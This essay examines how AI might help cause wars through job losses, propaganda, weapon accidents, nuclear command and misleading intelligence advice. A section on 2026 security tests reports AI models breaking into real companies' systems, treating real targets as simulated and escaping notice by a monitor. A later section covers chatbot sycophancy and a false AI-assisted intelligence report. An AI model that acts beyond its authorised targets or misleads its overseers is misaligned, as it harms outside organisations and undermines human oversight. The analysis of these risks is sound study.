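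AI could make both of those alternatives easier. In an ordinary recession, a government loses tax revenue just as more people need help. If companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, the economy may keep growing, and the government could tax the profits to support people who lost their jobs. This would be harder in a country whose workers lost their jobs to foreign AI companies, since most of the profits would be abroad. As for suppression, RAND Europe's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (2024) lists AI-enabled repression among the technology's risks. A ruler who can identify the organisers of a protest in advance has less need to distract the public with a foreign conflict.

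### Why an unpopular leader might gamble

Some versions of the theory rely on psychology. People may blame a foreign country for their troubles, or unite against an outside threat. Another version, called gambling for resurrection, assumes only that a leader has little left to lose.

Suppose a leader cares only about staying in office, and a war has a 40 per cent chance of success. Victory would keep the leader in office, and defeat would mean removal. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of keeping office in peacetime has no reason to fight. If that chance falls to 20 per cent, going to war would raise it to 40 per cent.

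The result can change if leaders also care about what happens to them after they lose power. In the table, being voted out is still worth 0, but the disgrace of losing a war is worth −0.5 and prison is worth −1.

| Leader | Chance of keeping office in peacetime | Value of peace | Value of war | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular elected leader | 80% | 0.8 | 0.1 | Peace |
| Unpopular elected leader | 20% | 0.2 | 0.1 | Peace |
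| Ruler who faces prison if overthrown or defeated | 20% | −0.6 | −0.2 | War |

Whether a leader gains by fighting depends on how they would lose power, not just on how likely they are to lose it. Chiozza and Goemans argue in *Leaders and International Conflict* that leaders who expect to leave office through elections have little to gain from conflict and much to lose, while the opposite is true of leaders who fear a coup or revolution. If they are right, mass unemployment would be more likely to lead to war in a country where governments fall by force than in one where voters can replace them.

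### What the statistics show

Early studies of American presidents often found signs of diversion. In *War Politics* (1995), Gregory Hess and Athanasios Orphanides found that between 1953 and 1988 the United States started or escalated a conflict in more than 60 per cent of the years when the president was up for re-election and the economy was weak, compared with about 30 per cent of other years. The difference is large, but it comes from only 36 years of one country's history.

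Comparisons of many countries have given weaker results. One difficulty is that a leader's insecurity may lead to a crisis, and a crisis may make the leader less secure. Chiozza and Goemans (2003), in *Peace through Insecurity*, tried to separate the two effects using data on 1,505 leaders from 162 countries between 1919 and 1992. They first used factors such as the leader's age and the number of bordering countries to estimate each leader's yearly risk of losing office and of starting an international crisis. They then tested how each estimated risk affected the other.

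Their results contradict the theory. The average leader had about a 1 per cent chance of starting a crisis in any year, and leaders at low risk of losing office were roughly three times as likely to do so as those at high risk. Chiozza and Goemans also found no sign that the public rallied behind leaders. Leaders were more likely to be removed when a crisis became more likely. Winning a conflict did help leaders stay in office, as gambling for resurrection requires, but insecure leaders were still less likely to start a crisis.

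The method depends on some debatable assumptions. For example, Chiozza and Goemans assume that age affects a leader's risk of losing office but has no direct effect on the decision to start a crisis. Michael Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Allan Stam later found in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (2005) that older leaders were more likely to start disputes. The data also describe each leader separately, so they leave out the balance of forces with a particular opponent, and they cover crises, most of which stop short of war.

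Studies may also disagree because a leader in trouble at home can want a conflict but have no opportunity to start one. Brett Ashley Leeds and David Davis (1997), in *Domestic Political Vulnerability and International Disputes*, compared 18 industrial democracies and found no consistent link between trouble at home and starting disputes, but they did find that other states behaved less aggressively towards a government in trouble. If rivals avoid giving such a leader an excuse, the record will contain few diversionary wars even if many leaders would have welcomed one. But Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, when revolution had left the Iranian army in disarray, so a country in upheaval may be more likely to suffer an attack than to launch one.

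Results also depend on which countries a study includes. In *Rivalry and Diversionary Uses of Force* (2004), Sara McLaughlin Mitchell and Brandon Prins linked high inflation to the use of force among states that already had a long-standing rival. A study that also includes countries with no obvious enemy could miss the effect. The United States and China are rivals in this sense, but a leader who wants a quick success has good reason to avoid a conflict with a nuclear power.

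Rallies are also too small and too short to support the theory. In *Presidents, the Use of Military Force, and Public Opinion* (1993), Bradley Lian and John Oneal examined 102 American uses of force between 1950 and 1984 and found that, on average, the president's approval rating did not change. Large rallies do occur, but they fade. George H. W. Bush had an approval rating of 89 per cent after the Gulf War in early 1991 and lost the election the following year, largely because of the economy. A president whose voters had lost their jobs to AI could likewise expect to be voted out despite a wartime rally.

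### The Falklands and Cyprus

Argentina's military government seized the British-held Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982, three days after a demonstration against it in Buenos Aires. Many scholars have treated the invasion as the classic diversionary war.

In *The Limits of Diversion*, Fravel (2010) studied this case and Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus because the theory should explain both easily. If it fails there, it probably explains little elsewhere. Fravel found little evidence of diversion in either case. Turkey had an obvious external reason to invade, because a coup backed by Greece's military rulers had overthrown the president of Cyprus five days earlier.

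In 2012, Argentina declassified testimony that the junta's leaders and other senior officials had given under oath to a government commission within a year of the Falklands War. Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino (2019), in *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?*, used this testimony to show that the junta made its key decision on 5 January 1982, at least two months before conditions at home deteriorated. The junta planned to invade in May, but brought the date forward when a confrontation on the island of South Georgia escalated. It prepared no propaganda campaign, and the economy minister learned of the landing only afterwards.

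The junta had also taken military risks when it was popular. In December 1978, a few months after Argentina won the football World Cup and with the economy recovering, it launched an operation to take disputed islands from Chile. The ships turned back in a storm about 20 nautical miles from the Chilean coast, and the Pope then mediated. Schenoni and his co-authors think the junta was trying to reverse Argentina's decline and recover what it saw as lost territory. People often take bigger risks to undo a loss than to make a gain. The junta was also a small, isolated group of officers with few advisers to restrain them.

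The officers had reason to deny sending soldiers to die for their own popularity, although the commission checked their accounts against one another. The January date does not entirely rule out domestic motives either, because inflation had passed 100 per cent in 1981 and the junta had just replaced its president. Oakes (2006), in *Diversionary War and Argentina's Invasion of the Falkland Islands*, objects that studies of unrest and war often leave out other variables that shape a government's choice, such as whether it can use repression instead. Schenoni and his co-authors reply that the junta could still use repression, since it had put down the demonstration on 30 March.

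Whatever the motive, the invasion brought cheering crowds into the streets of Buenos Aires. The junta's president, Leopoldo Galtieri, lost power within days of Argentina's surrender in June.

Governments can also respond to trouble at home by making peace abroad. In *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), Fravel found that China had offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949. It was most willing to compromise when it faced internal threats, such as the 1959 revolt in Tibet, because it wanted its neighbours' help in restoring control. This record is a better guide to how China might react to unemployment caused by AI than the behaviour of American presidents is, though China has not offered to give up its claim to Taiwan.

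### How much upheaval AI has caused

So far, AI has not caused unemployment on the scale this pathway would require. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. That is about 1 per cent of all American jobs. According to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

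The report names AI as a possible cause but does not estimate how many of the missing jobs are due to it. Higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom could also explain part of the gap. The gap comes from companies not hiring people rather than from layoffs. This may cause less anger than mass layoffs would, because nobody can identify the job they would have had, but it could leave many young graduates frustrated for years.

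These figures may be a poor guide to what comes next. Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will outperform people at nearly all computer work by the end of 2027. If he is right, far more jobs would be at risk within a short time. Governments would also have less time to retrain people or set up new benefits.

RAND's historical example of severe economic upheaval is the Great Depression. In 1933, about a quarter of American workers had no job. The United States did not seek a foreign war, and from 1935 Congress passed a series of laws to keep the country out of other countries' conflicts. But Japanese army officers seized Manchuria in 1931 without their government's approval, partly because they thought its resources would protect Japan from economic crises.

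Germany is the most worrying case, because the Depression helped bring to power a leader who wanted war. The Nazi party won less than 3 per cent of the vote in 1928 and 37 per cent in July 1932, when about six million Germans were unemployed. Hitler had advocated conquest in the east since the 1920s. He did not invade Poland to distract the unemployed, since rearmament had left Germany short of workers by 1939.

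Job losses from AI could contribute to a war by helping an aggressive movement win power, even if unpopular leaders seldom start wars to save themselves. Such a war might come years after the job losses. Most statistical studies of diversion would miss the connection because they compare a leader's troubles with conflicts in the same year or soon afterwards. Historians would disagree about how much AI had to do with the war, as they still do about the Depression's role.

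### Propaganda that inflames the public

AI could also stir up public anger without putting anyone out of work. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon considers mass subversion a more serious danger than the weapons he doubts AI can provide. He expects AI to help individuals, small groups and states run more effective influence campaigns, which would spread distrust and make it harder for governments and societies to act together. He also thinks governments would find it very hard to agree on limits.

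Fearon does not expect these campaigns to unite a country behind a single message. He thinks it is fanciful that an AI could quickly persuade a large majority of anything its owner wanted. In democracies, social media has so far produced dozens of incompatible accounts of reality and less trust in everyone, and he thinks AI will probably make this worse. A public like that would be hard to lead into a war, but it might also be hard to rally in defence of an ally, and this could embolden a rival that noticed.

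AI can write persuasive propaganda. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein et al., 2024) tested articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020, on more than 8,000 Americans. Among people who read no article, 24 per cent agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 44 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version and 47 per cent of those who read real foreign propaganda. Today's models are far more capable, but the experiment measured opinions immediately after people had read a single article, and did not measure whether they would demand a war or whether a government would listen.

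A doctored text contributed to the Franco-Prussian War. In July 1870, the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck shortened a report of a conversation between his king and the French ambassador so that it sounded like an insult, and gave it to the press. Crowds in Paris called for war, and France declared it six days later. France's leaders were already alarmed about Prussia's growing power and close to fighting when the text appeared. A convincing fake video could now have a similar effect within hours.

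The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a more recent test. False reports spread widely, including a fake video in which a Pakistani military spokesman appeared to admit that Pakistan had lost two aircraft. Some Indian television channels wrongly reported an attack on the port of Karachi. These false reports did not start the conflict, because India had already decided to strike after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, and they did not prevent a ceasefire after four days. Both governments had their own information about the fighting and strong reasons to stop, which may be why public anger had so little effect.

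### Growth and the appeal of conquest

AI could also give countries less reason to fight by making them richer. Suppose a country produces $1 trillion a year and could gain $10 billion a year by seizing a neighbour's province. A war that interrupted a tenth of one year's output would cost $100 billion, or ten years of the province's income. If AI tripled the country's output but did not make the province more productive, the same interruption would cost $300 billion, or 30 years of that income. In Fearon's bargaining model, more settlements become acceptable when the costs of war rise relative to the prize.

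The evidence that economic growth prevents war is mixed. Erik Gartzke found in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that economic development makes neighbours less likely to fight each other but countries more likely to fight far from home, because they can afford to. Growth does little to settle disputes over land that people value for national or religious reasons. If AI makes one country rich much faster than its rival, the rival may fear the shift in power more than it values its own smaller gains.

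Chiozza and Goemans found that economic growth directly reduces the chance that a leader will start a crisis, but also makes the leader more secure in office, and secure leaders start more crises. The two effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers measured growth by the increase in energy use per person, which would be a poor guide to prosperity in an economy where data centres used much of the extra electricity and many people had lost their jobs.

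## Accidents and systems acting outside orders

In RAND's fifth pathway, an AI system kills people without any leader having ordered it. It might mistake a fishing boat for a missile boat, fly across a border or keep attacking after its orders have changed. The victims' government concludes that the attack was deliberate and retaliates, and the two countries' leaders fail to contain the fighting. Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that the loss of a drone would seldom start such an escalation, so the danger comes mainly from machines that kill people.

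Even deadly accidents rarely lead to war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that no war since 1700 had been accidental, although many had been longer and bloodier than anyone intended. The closest case to an accidental war may be the clash at the Marco Polo Bridge near Beijing in July 1937. Japanese troops on a night exercise heard shots and found that one of their soldiers was missing. He soon came back, and local commanders agreed to a truce, but both governments sent reinforcements and were at war within weeks. China's leaders had decided to make no more concessions, and many Japanese officers wanted a confrontation. The incident helps explain when the war began, but the conflict went back at least to Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931.

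AI could make accidents harder to contain because the victim may not know whether a weapon was following orders, had a software fault or was controlled by a hacker from a third country. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), one state may mistake another's system failure for a deliberate signal. If malfunctions become common, governments may find it easier to believe an honest apology, but a state that wants to test its rival's defences will also have a more believable excuse.

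Automated weapons have already killed people by mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen, after software classified the aircraft as enemy missiles. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz attributes these deaths to misplaced confidence in the software. The airmen and the crews that fired were on the same side, so nobody had reason to retaliate.

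### Flash wars

In a flash war, automated systems on both sides would respond to each other too quickly for anyone to intervene, whereas leaders usually have hours or days to find out what happened after a single accident. The name comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones share index down by about 9 per cent, with most of the fall coming within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, but no outside body could pause a war.

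Two automated systems could escalate a conflict even if each followed a rule that seemed reasonable to its designers. Suppose one country's system answers every attack with one and a half times the force, and the other's answers with four-fifths. Each round multiplies the force by 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2. After ten rounds the attacks are about six times as strong, even though one side always responds with less force than it received. If the first system answered with only 1.1 times the force, the multiplier would be 0.88 and the exchange would die out. Neither side can calculate the multiplier in advance, because each keeps its rule secret.

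People can escalate in the same way, but leaders have ten days to stop ten rounds of escalation if each round takes a day, and only ten minutes if each takes a minute. Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outpaces human control a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar", according to CNAS (2021). Paul Scharre warns in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that faster, more automated fighting could also make a war harder to end. In a wargame for RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended.

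The evidence for flash wars is otherwise mostly theoretical. Software can decide in milliseconds, but a drone still needs minutes to reach a ship, and a force that has fired its missiles has to reload. A flash war is therefore most plausible in cyberspace, or between swarms of drones already within range of each other. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre expected warfare to shift towards such swarms over the next several decades. Commanders could reduce the danger by limiting what a system may do without approval. For example, they could let it shoot down incoming missiles but not attack the base that launched them.

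### The attack on the USS Stark

On the night of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The pilot apparently never saw the ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says* (1987). He relied on his radar and believed his target was inside a zone where Iraq treated every ship as hostile. He also claimed he had not heard the frigate's two radio warnings. The pilot was applying a simple rule to a radar contact, so an autonomous missile could easily make the same mistake.

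The Stark's crew reacted slowly. An American surveillance plane had told them more than an hour earlier that the jet was probably Iraqi and friendly. A lookout reported an incoming missile, but the officer directing the ship's defence did not get the message, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. The ship's anti-missile gun was on standby. A fully automatic defence might have saved the crew. But if it could also fire at aircraft, it might have shot down an Iraqi jet on another night when the pilot meant no harm.

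After a deadly Iraqi attack on a US ship, the US Navy told an aircraft carrier to stay in the Mediterranean for possible strikes on Iraq, but later let it move on (Hunt and Arevalo, 2022). Iraq apologised and later paid about $27 million in compensation for the deaths. The two governments held a joint inquiry and agreed on secret procedures to prevent another attack, though they still disagreed about where the ship had been. US support for Iraq against Iran also helped keep the incident from escalating, because the United States did not want to weaken Iraq, and President Reagan called Iran the villain.

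The United States responded much more forcefully to two Iranian attacks that killed no Americans than to the attack that killed 37. That October, an Iranian missile hit a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and US forces destroyed two Iranian oil platforms. The following April, after an Iranian mine damaged an American frigate, US forces sank an Iranian frigate and several smaller vessels. The response was stronger partly because the United States considered the Iranian attacks deliberate, but also because it saw Iran as an enemy.

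The main safeguard in the Stark case was that neither government wanted a war with the other, and AI would not have removed it. AI might even have made the inquiry easier, because an autonomous weapon could keep a record of what its sensors detected, whereas American investigators never interviewed the Iraqi pilot. However, a government might refuse to share that record because a rival could learn from it how to deceive the weapon. The case is also a poor guide to a crisis between enemies. If a Chinese drone killed 37 American sailors near Taiwan, Washington would have far more reason to suspect a deliberate attack.

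### The airliners shot down in 1988 and 2020

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had been fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew thought the airliner was an attacking fighter. The ship's combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. Software acting directly on the recorded data might have held fire, but it would still have had only minutes to tell an airliner from a fighter.

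Many Iranian leaders believed the attack was deliberate, so this case reached the step in RAND's chain where the victim sees intent. Iran still did not go to war with the United States. It was exhausted after nearly eight years of fighting Iraq, and about two weeks after the attack it accepted a UN ceasefire resolution. Some historians think the shootdown contributed to that decision because Iran's leaders feared the Americans were entering the war on Iraq's side. In Fearon's terms, a government that lowers its estimate of its chances becomes more willing to settle. AI would not have removed these reasons for restraint, but a stronger country in Iran's position might have retaliated.

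On 8 January 2020 Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner shortly after take-off from Tehran, killing 176 people. Hours earlier it had fired missiles at bases in Iraq used by American troops, in revenge for the killing of General Soleimani, and its air-defence crews were expecting a counter-attack. Iranian investigators said that a missile crew had moved its launcher without realigning it correctly, so the crew misread the direction the airliner was coming from. The operator could not reach his commanders and fired without permission.

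Iran denied responsibility for three days. The dead were mostly Iranians and Canadians, and the governments that had lost citizens demanded compensation rather than revenge. Trump had also decided not to retaliate for Iran's missile attack, which had killed no Americans.

An AI system connected to the misaligned launcher would have received the same wrong data. If the launcher had been unable to fire without permission, the lost connection would have prevented it from shooting at the airliner. Drones that keep attacking after jamming cuts their radio link, as some in Ukraine do, lack this protection.

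### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and they accepted his judgement. The World Economic Forum recounts that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles. Petrov later explained that a real surprise attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that ground radar showed nothing, and that he did not fully trust the new system.

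It is unclear how close this came to causing a nuclear war. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and Soviet leaders would have had to believe the warning and order retaliation within minutes. But they were already nervous. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

Petrov's scepticism was also statistically sound. Suppose a surprise attack came once a century, and a warning system never missed an attack but gave a false alarm one day in a thousand. Over a century it would give one correct warning and about 36 false ones, so any alarm would have less than a 3 per cent chance of being real. If a second sensor had the same error rate and failed independently of the first, both would give a false alarm on the same day only about once in 2,700 years.

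Programmers could build this reasoning into AI, including Petrov's rule about the size of an attack. Horowitz points out that software could recognise a launch or a false alarm faster than people can, which would give leaders more time to think. But nobody has records of real nuclear attacks to train it on, so developers would have to rely on simulations, which could easily leave out something like an unusual reflection from clouds. If one program interpreted the data from both sensors, a single error could also affect both warnings, and the 2,700-year figure would no longer apply. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) lists three main factors that determine how risky it is to use AI around nuclear weapons, and one of them is relying on AI as a single point of failure.

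A future Petrov might also trust the machine more. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored instruments with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse, because they missed events it didn't flag and followed its recommendations even when their training and other, fully accurate instruments contradicted them. An officer whose warning system had worked perfectly for ten years would probably find it harder to overrule than Petrov found his.

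### AI models that attacked real targets

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI reported that its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then checked more than 141,000 of its test runs and found three incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It later found a fourth. Meta confirmed a similar case, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's model got into three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

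In Anthropic's four cases, the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. The company first described the incidents as mainly operational failures. In September, after a closer investigation, it also blamed the models' behaviour, saying they had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

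In one of these cases, Claude Opus 4.7, like the Iraqi pilot who attacked the Stark, relied on an assumption about what it was allowed to attack. It was supposed to attack a fictional company but found a real one with the same name. In its written reasoning, the model correctly identified the company as real, then treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic repeated parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

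Another model stopped after concluding that its target was real, but this may have been luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran the episode. The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. In a simulation of that incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic also found that one of its automated monitors would have missed the original incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. An armed force that used one AI system to supervise another could face the same problem.

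None of these incidents is known to have caused a dispute between governments. Anthropic notified those affected and published its findings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute reported the incident itself.

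The tests show that an AI system ordered to attack one target can attack another, which is the first step in RAND's pathway. They provide much less evidence about how a government would respond. The models were not controlling weapons, and Anthropic had removed safeguards it uses in its products. But if an American company's model damaged China's power grid during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing might not believe that a badly configured test was responsible, especially since the American armed forces have used commercial models in war.

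### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a non-binding agreement that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 also calls for human control, though as a statement of policy. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in a 2022 UN working paper, to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That seems to cover early warning as well as launch, but Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the working paper does not mention AI.

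Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined neither the 2022 paper nor the 2024 statement. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. This may refer to standing orders for officers rather than a launch by computer. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for retaliating if an attack killed its leaders. Accounts differ on how it worked, but according to Horowitz, in most of them the system would pass launch authority to local commanders and send out the order to fire if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the general staff.

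Horowitz thinks a state's willingness to automate depends largely on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a surprise attack. The United States has little reason to take the risk. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted, because they have more reason to fear losing their weapons or leaders in a first strike. The countries that have promised to keep humans in control may therefore be the ones least tempted to automate.

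Singer doubts that any government will delegate a launch to AI. He points to leaders' confidence in their own judgement, the lack of data from nuclear wars, and how easily an enemy might deceive the software. Armed forces also gain little from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which are mostly large and selected in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from China's armed forces found none for nuclear decisions. Perimeter is some evidence against him, since it shows that a government can partly automate retaliation if it fears losing its leaders. But the system seems to have left humans a role even then.

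### A nuclear crisis that begins with conventional weapons

Even if Singer is right about launch, AI could contribute to a nuclear war in other ways. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once ran Project Maven, agrees there is no evidence that any state plans to put AI directly into its nuclear command, but he worries more about the systems around it. The Air Force alone has over 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, and many other networks and sensors feed information into them. An error in ordinary surveillance software could spread through these connections and reach a president who did not know AI was involved.

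Conventional and nuclear forces may also share equipment. In a 2020 interview quoted by The Nation, General John Hyten said that the planned network for American conventional operations and the nuclear command system would have to inform each other. If an autonomous weapon hit a Chinese radar or command post that served both kinds of forces, Chinese leaders might think the United States was trying to disarm them. Human control over nuclear launches would not prevent this, because the leaders in control would be the ones who misread the strike.

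Singer accepts much of this argument and is particularly concerned about hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI to manoeuvre around defences. He thinks they could cut the time for assessing an attack from 15–30 minutes to less than 10. His estimate may overstate the change for countries with good infrared satellites, which can detect the rocket that launches such a weapon. A country that relies on ground radar would lose more warning time.

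Singer's case against automated launch is stronger than the case that AI is safe in warning and conventional systems. A false alarm or stray attack would still lead to nuclear war only if leaders decided to use nuclear weapons. In 1983, 1987, 1988 and 2020, people either recognised the error or had strong reasons not to fight. Leaders would be least likely to have such reasons if the accident happened during a war between nuclear powers, when each side already expected an attack and had little time to ask the other for an explanation.

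Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the one the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to prevent clashes between their navies. Governments would share information about how they deploy such systems but would not have to reveal how the software identifies targets, so the agreement may be easier to negotiate than a ban. The Stark inquiry suggests that even a limited arrangement could help, since the United States and Iraq agreed on how to avoid another attack without agreeing on where the ship had been.

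## AI advice that misleads leaders

In RAND's sixth pathway, leaders keep full control of their forces but blunder into war because they misunderstand the situation after software gives them false information or a needlessly aggressive recommendation. For this to happen, the mistake has to get past the staff who handle it and change the leader's decision, and the other country has to respond with force rather than just a protest.

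Software could cause wars in this way even if its advice were right on average. Suppose two evenly matched states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, and fighting would cost each of them 0.1. If A's software puts A's chance of victory at 75 per cent, A will accept no less than 0.65. B knows the true odds and will concede at most 0.6, so they fight. If the software errs by the same amount in the other direction, A will accept as little as 0.15 and the two settle easily. Software that made each mistake equally often would have no bias towards war, but would still cause a war half the time.

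Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, introduce a special issue of 13 other articles on how AI could affect the decision to go to war. They expect governments to use AI in that decision because it already helps agencies collect and analyse intelligence, because no government wants its rivals to get ahead, and because American technology companies now offer their models for defence work. They admit this is still partly a forecast. Diplomats have paid the subject little attention. The declaration on military AI that 51 countries signed in 2023 deals with weapons, but a non-binding document that 61 states supported in 2024 lists miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks.

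### How errors reach a leader

Intelligence passes through many people between an intercepted message and a president's order. An analyst may ask a chatbot what a document means and then have it write the report. Other staff may use AI to condense fifty reports into a page, and planners may ask it for options and for the rival's likely reactions. The page can reach the president with no sign that AI wrote any of it. Shanahan has the same worry about nuclear command.

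Invented facts can enter advice as soon as an analyst asks a language model a question. The model builds its answer by predicting which words are likely to come next, so a false statement comes from the same process as a true one and reads just as smoothly. Current models are right far too often for coincidence to explain it, so Erskine and Miller go too far when they conclude that such models always make things up and are sometimes right by coincidence. But readers still can't tell from the wording which statements are wrong, and they have less reason to check a tool that is usually right.

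Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found this in five AI assistants and traced it partly to training on human ratings, because people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that matches their views to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users too much. An officer who asks a chatbot why a rival is preparing to attack may therefore get a list of reasons even if the rival is not preparing to attack.

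Agreement of this kind is especially misleading when it seems to come from several independent sources. Suppose a president thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival is about to attack. If an independent analyst who is right 80 per cent of the time says an attack is coming, the president should raise the estimate to 63 per cent. If a second, equally reliable analyst independently agrees, the estimate should rise to 87 per cent. But if both analysts got their answer by putting the president's suspicion to the same chatbot, and it simply agreed, the president has learned nothing and the estimate should stay at 30 per cent.

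The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which often cooperate badly. Erskine and Miller expect them to use different AI systems and sometimes to give the president conflicting assessments. Conflicting assessments would be awkward in a crisis, but the president would see that the matter was uncertain. It might be worse if all 18 relied on similar models and made the same mistake.

Automation bias then makes people less likely to catch the error, though it affects some people more than others. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. An armed force that has just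 introduced chatbots probably has many people in the middle group.

Haste can remove the remaining checks. If a government believes its rival can use software to decide in minutes, it has a reason to skip the hour an analyst would need to read the original documents. This belief can do harm even if it is false, because each government may cut back on checking if it thinks the other already has.

### The Chinese ship

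CNN uncovered a case in which an AI error passed through several of these stages. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 18 September 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces began preparing to intercept the ship.

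Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) recounts how the error arose, according to CNN's sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined this with public information and classified intercepts, and got wrong what the ship was carrying. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up this conclusion in the usual format of an intelligence report and sent it out. Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) reports that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like any other intelligence product.

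Military aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were getting ready to board, when officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that a chatbot had helped to produce it and had got the cargo wrong, and they called off the operation. Neither Ynet nor Schuler explains who these officials were or what made them look again, so it is hard to know whether a routine procedure worked or someone happened to be suspicious.

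CNN's story depends on four unnamed people. Two of them described the preparations to board. One called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to requests for comment. The account of the preparations is fairly specific, but the remark about a war is one person's opinion of what would have happened next.

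It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. If the chatbot could search classified intercepts in government databases, it was probably a government system. That would not make it much more reliable, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are not necessarily very different from commercial products.

RAND expects human oversight to help prevent AI errors from causing wars. It did in this case, but very late. The analyst could have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest, and commanders could have asked for the evidence before sending aircraft. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems with different safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying their output. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first",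 which includes turning intelligence into military capabilities faster. The Pentagon's principles still require people to use appropriate judgement, but an officer who sees no sign that AI wrote a report may not know that it needs extra scrutiny.

A similar mistake in 1993 suggests what might have followed. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it, and it spent about three weeks stranded in international waters. Inspectors then searched it in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. China demanded an apology and the United States refused, but the dispute went no further. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) mistook it for a Yugoslav military agency. Three Chinese people died and crowds attacked American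 diplomatic buildings in China, but the Chinese government eventually accepted compensation.

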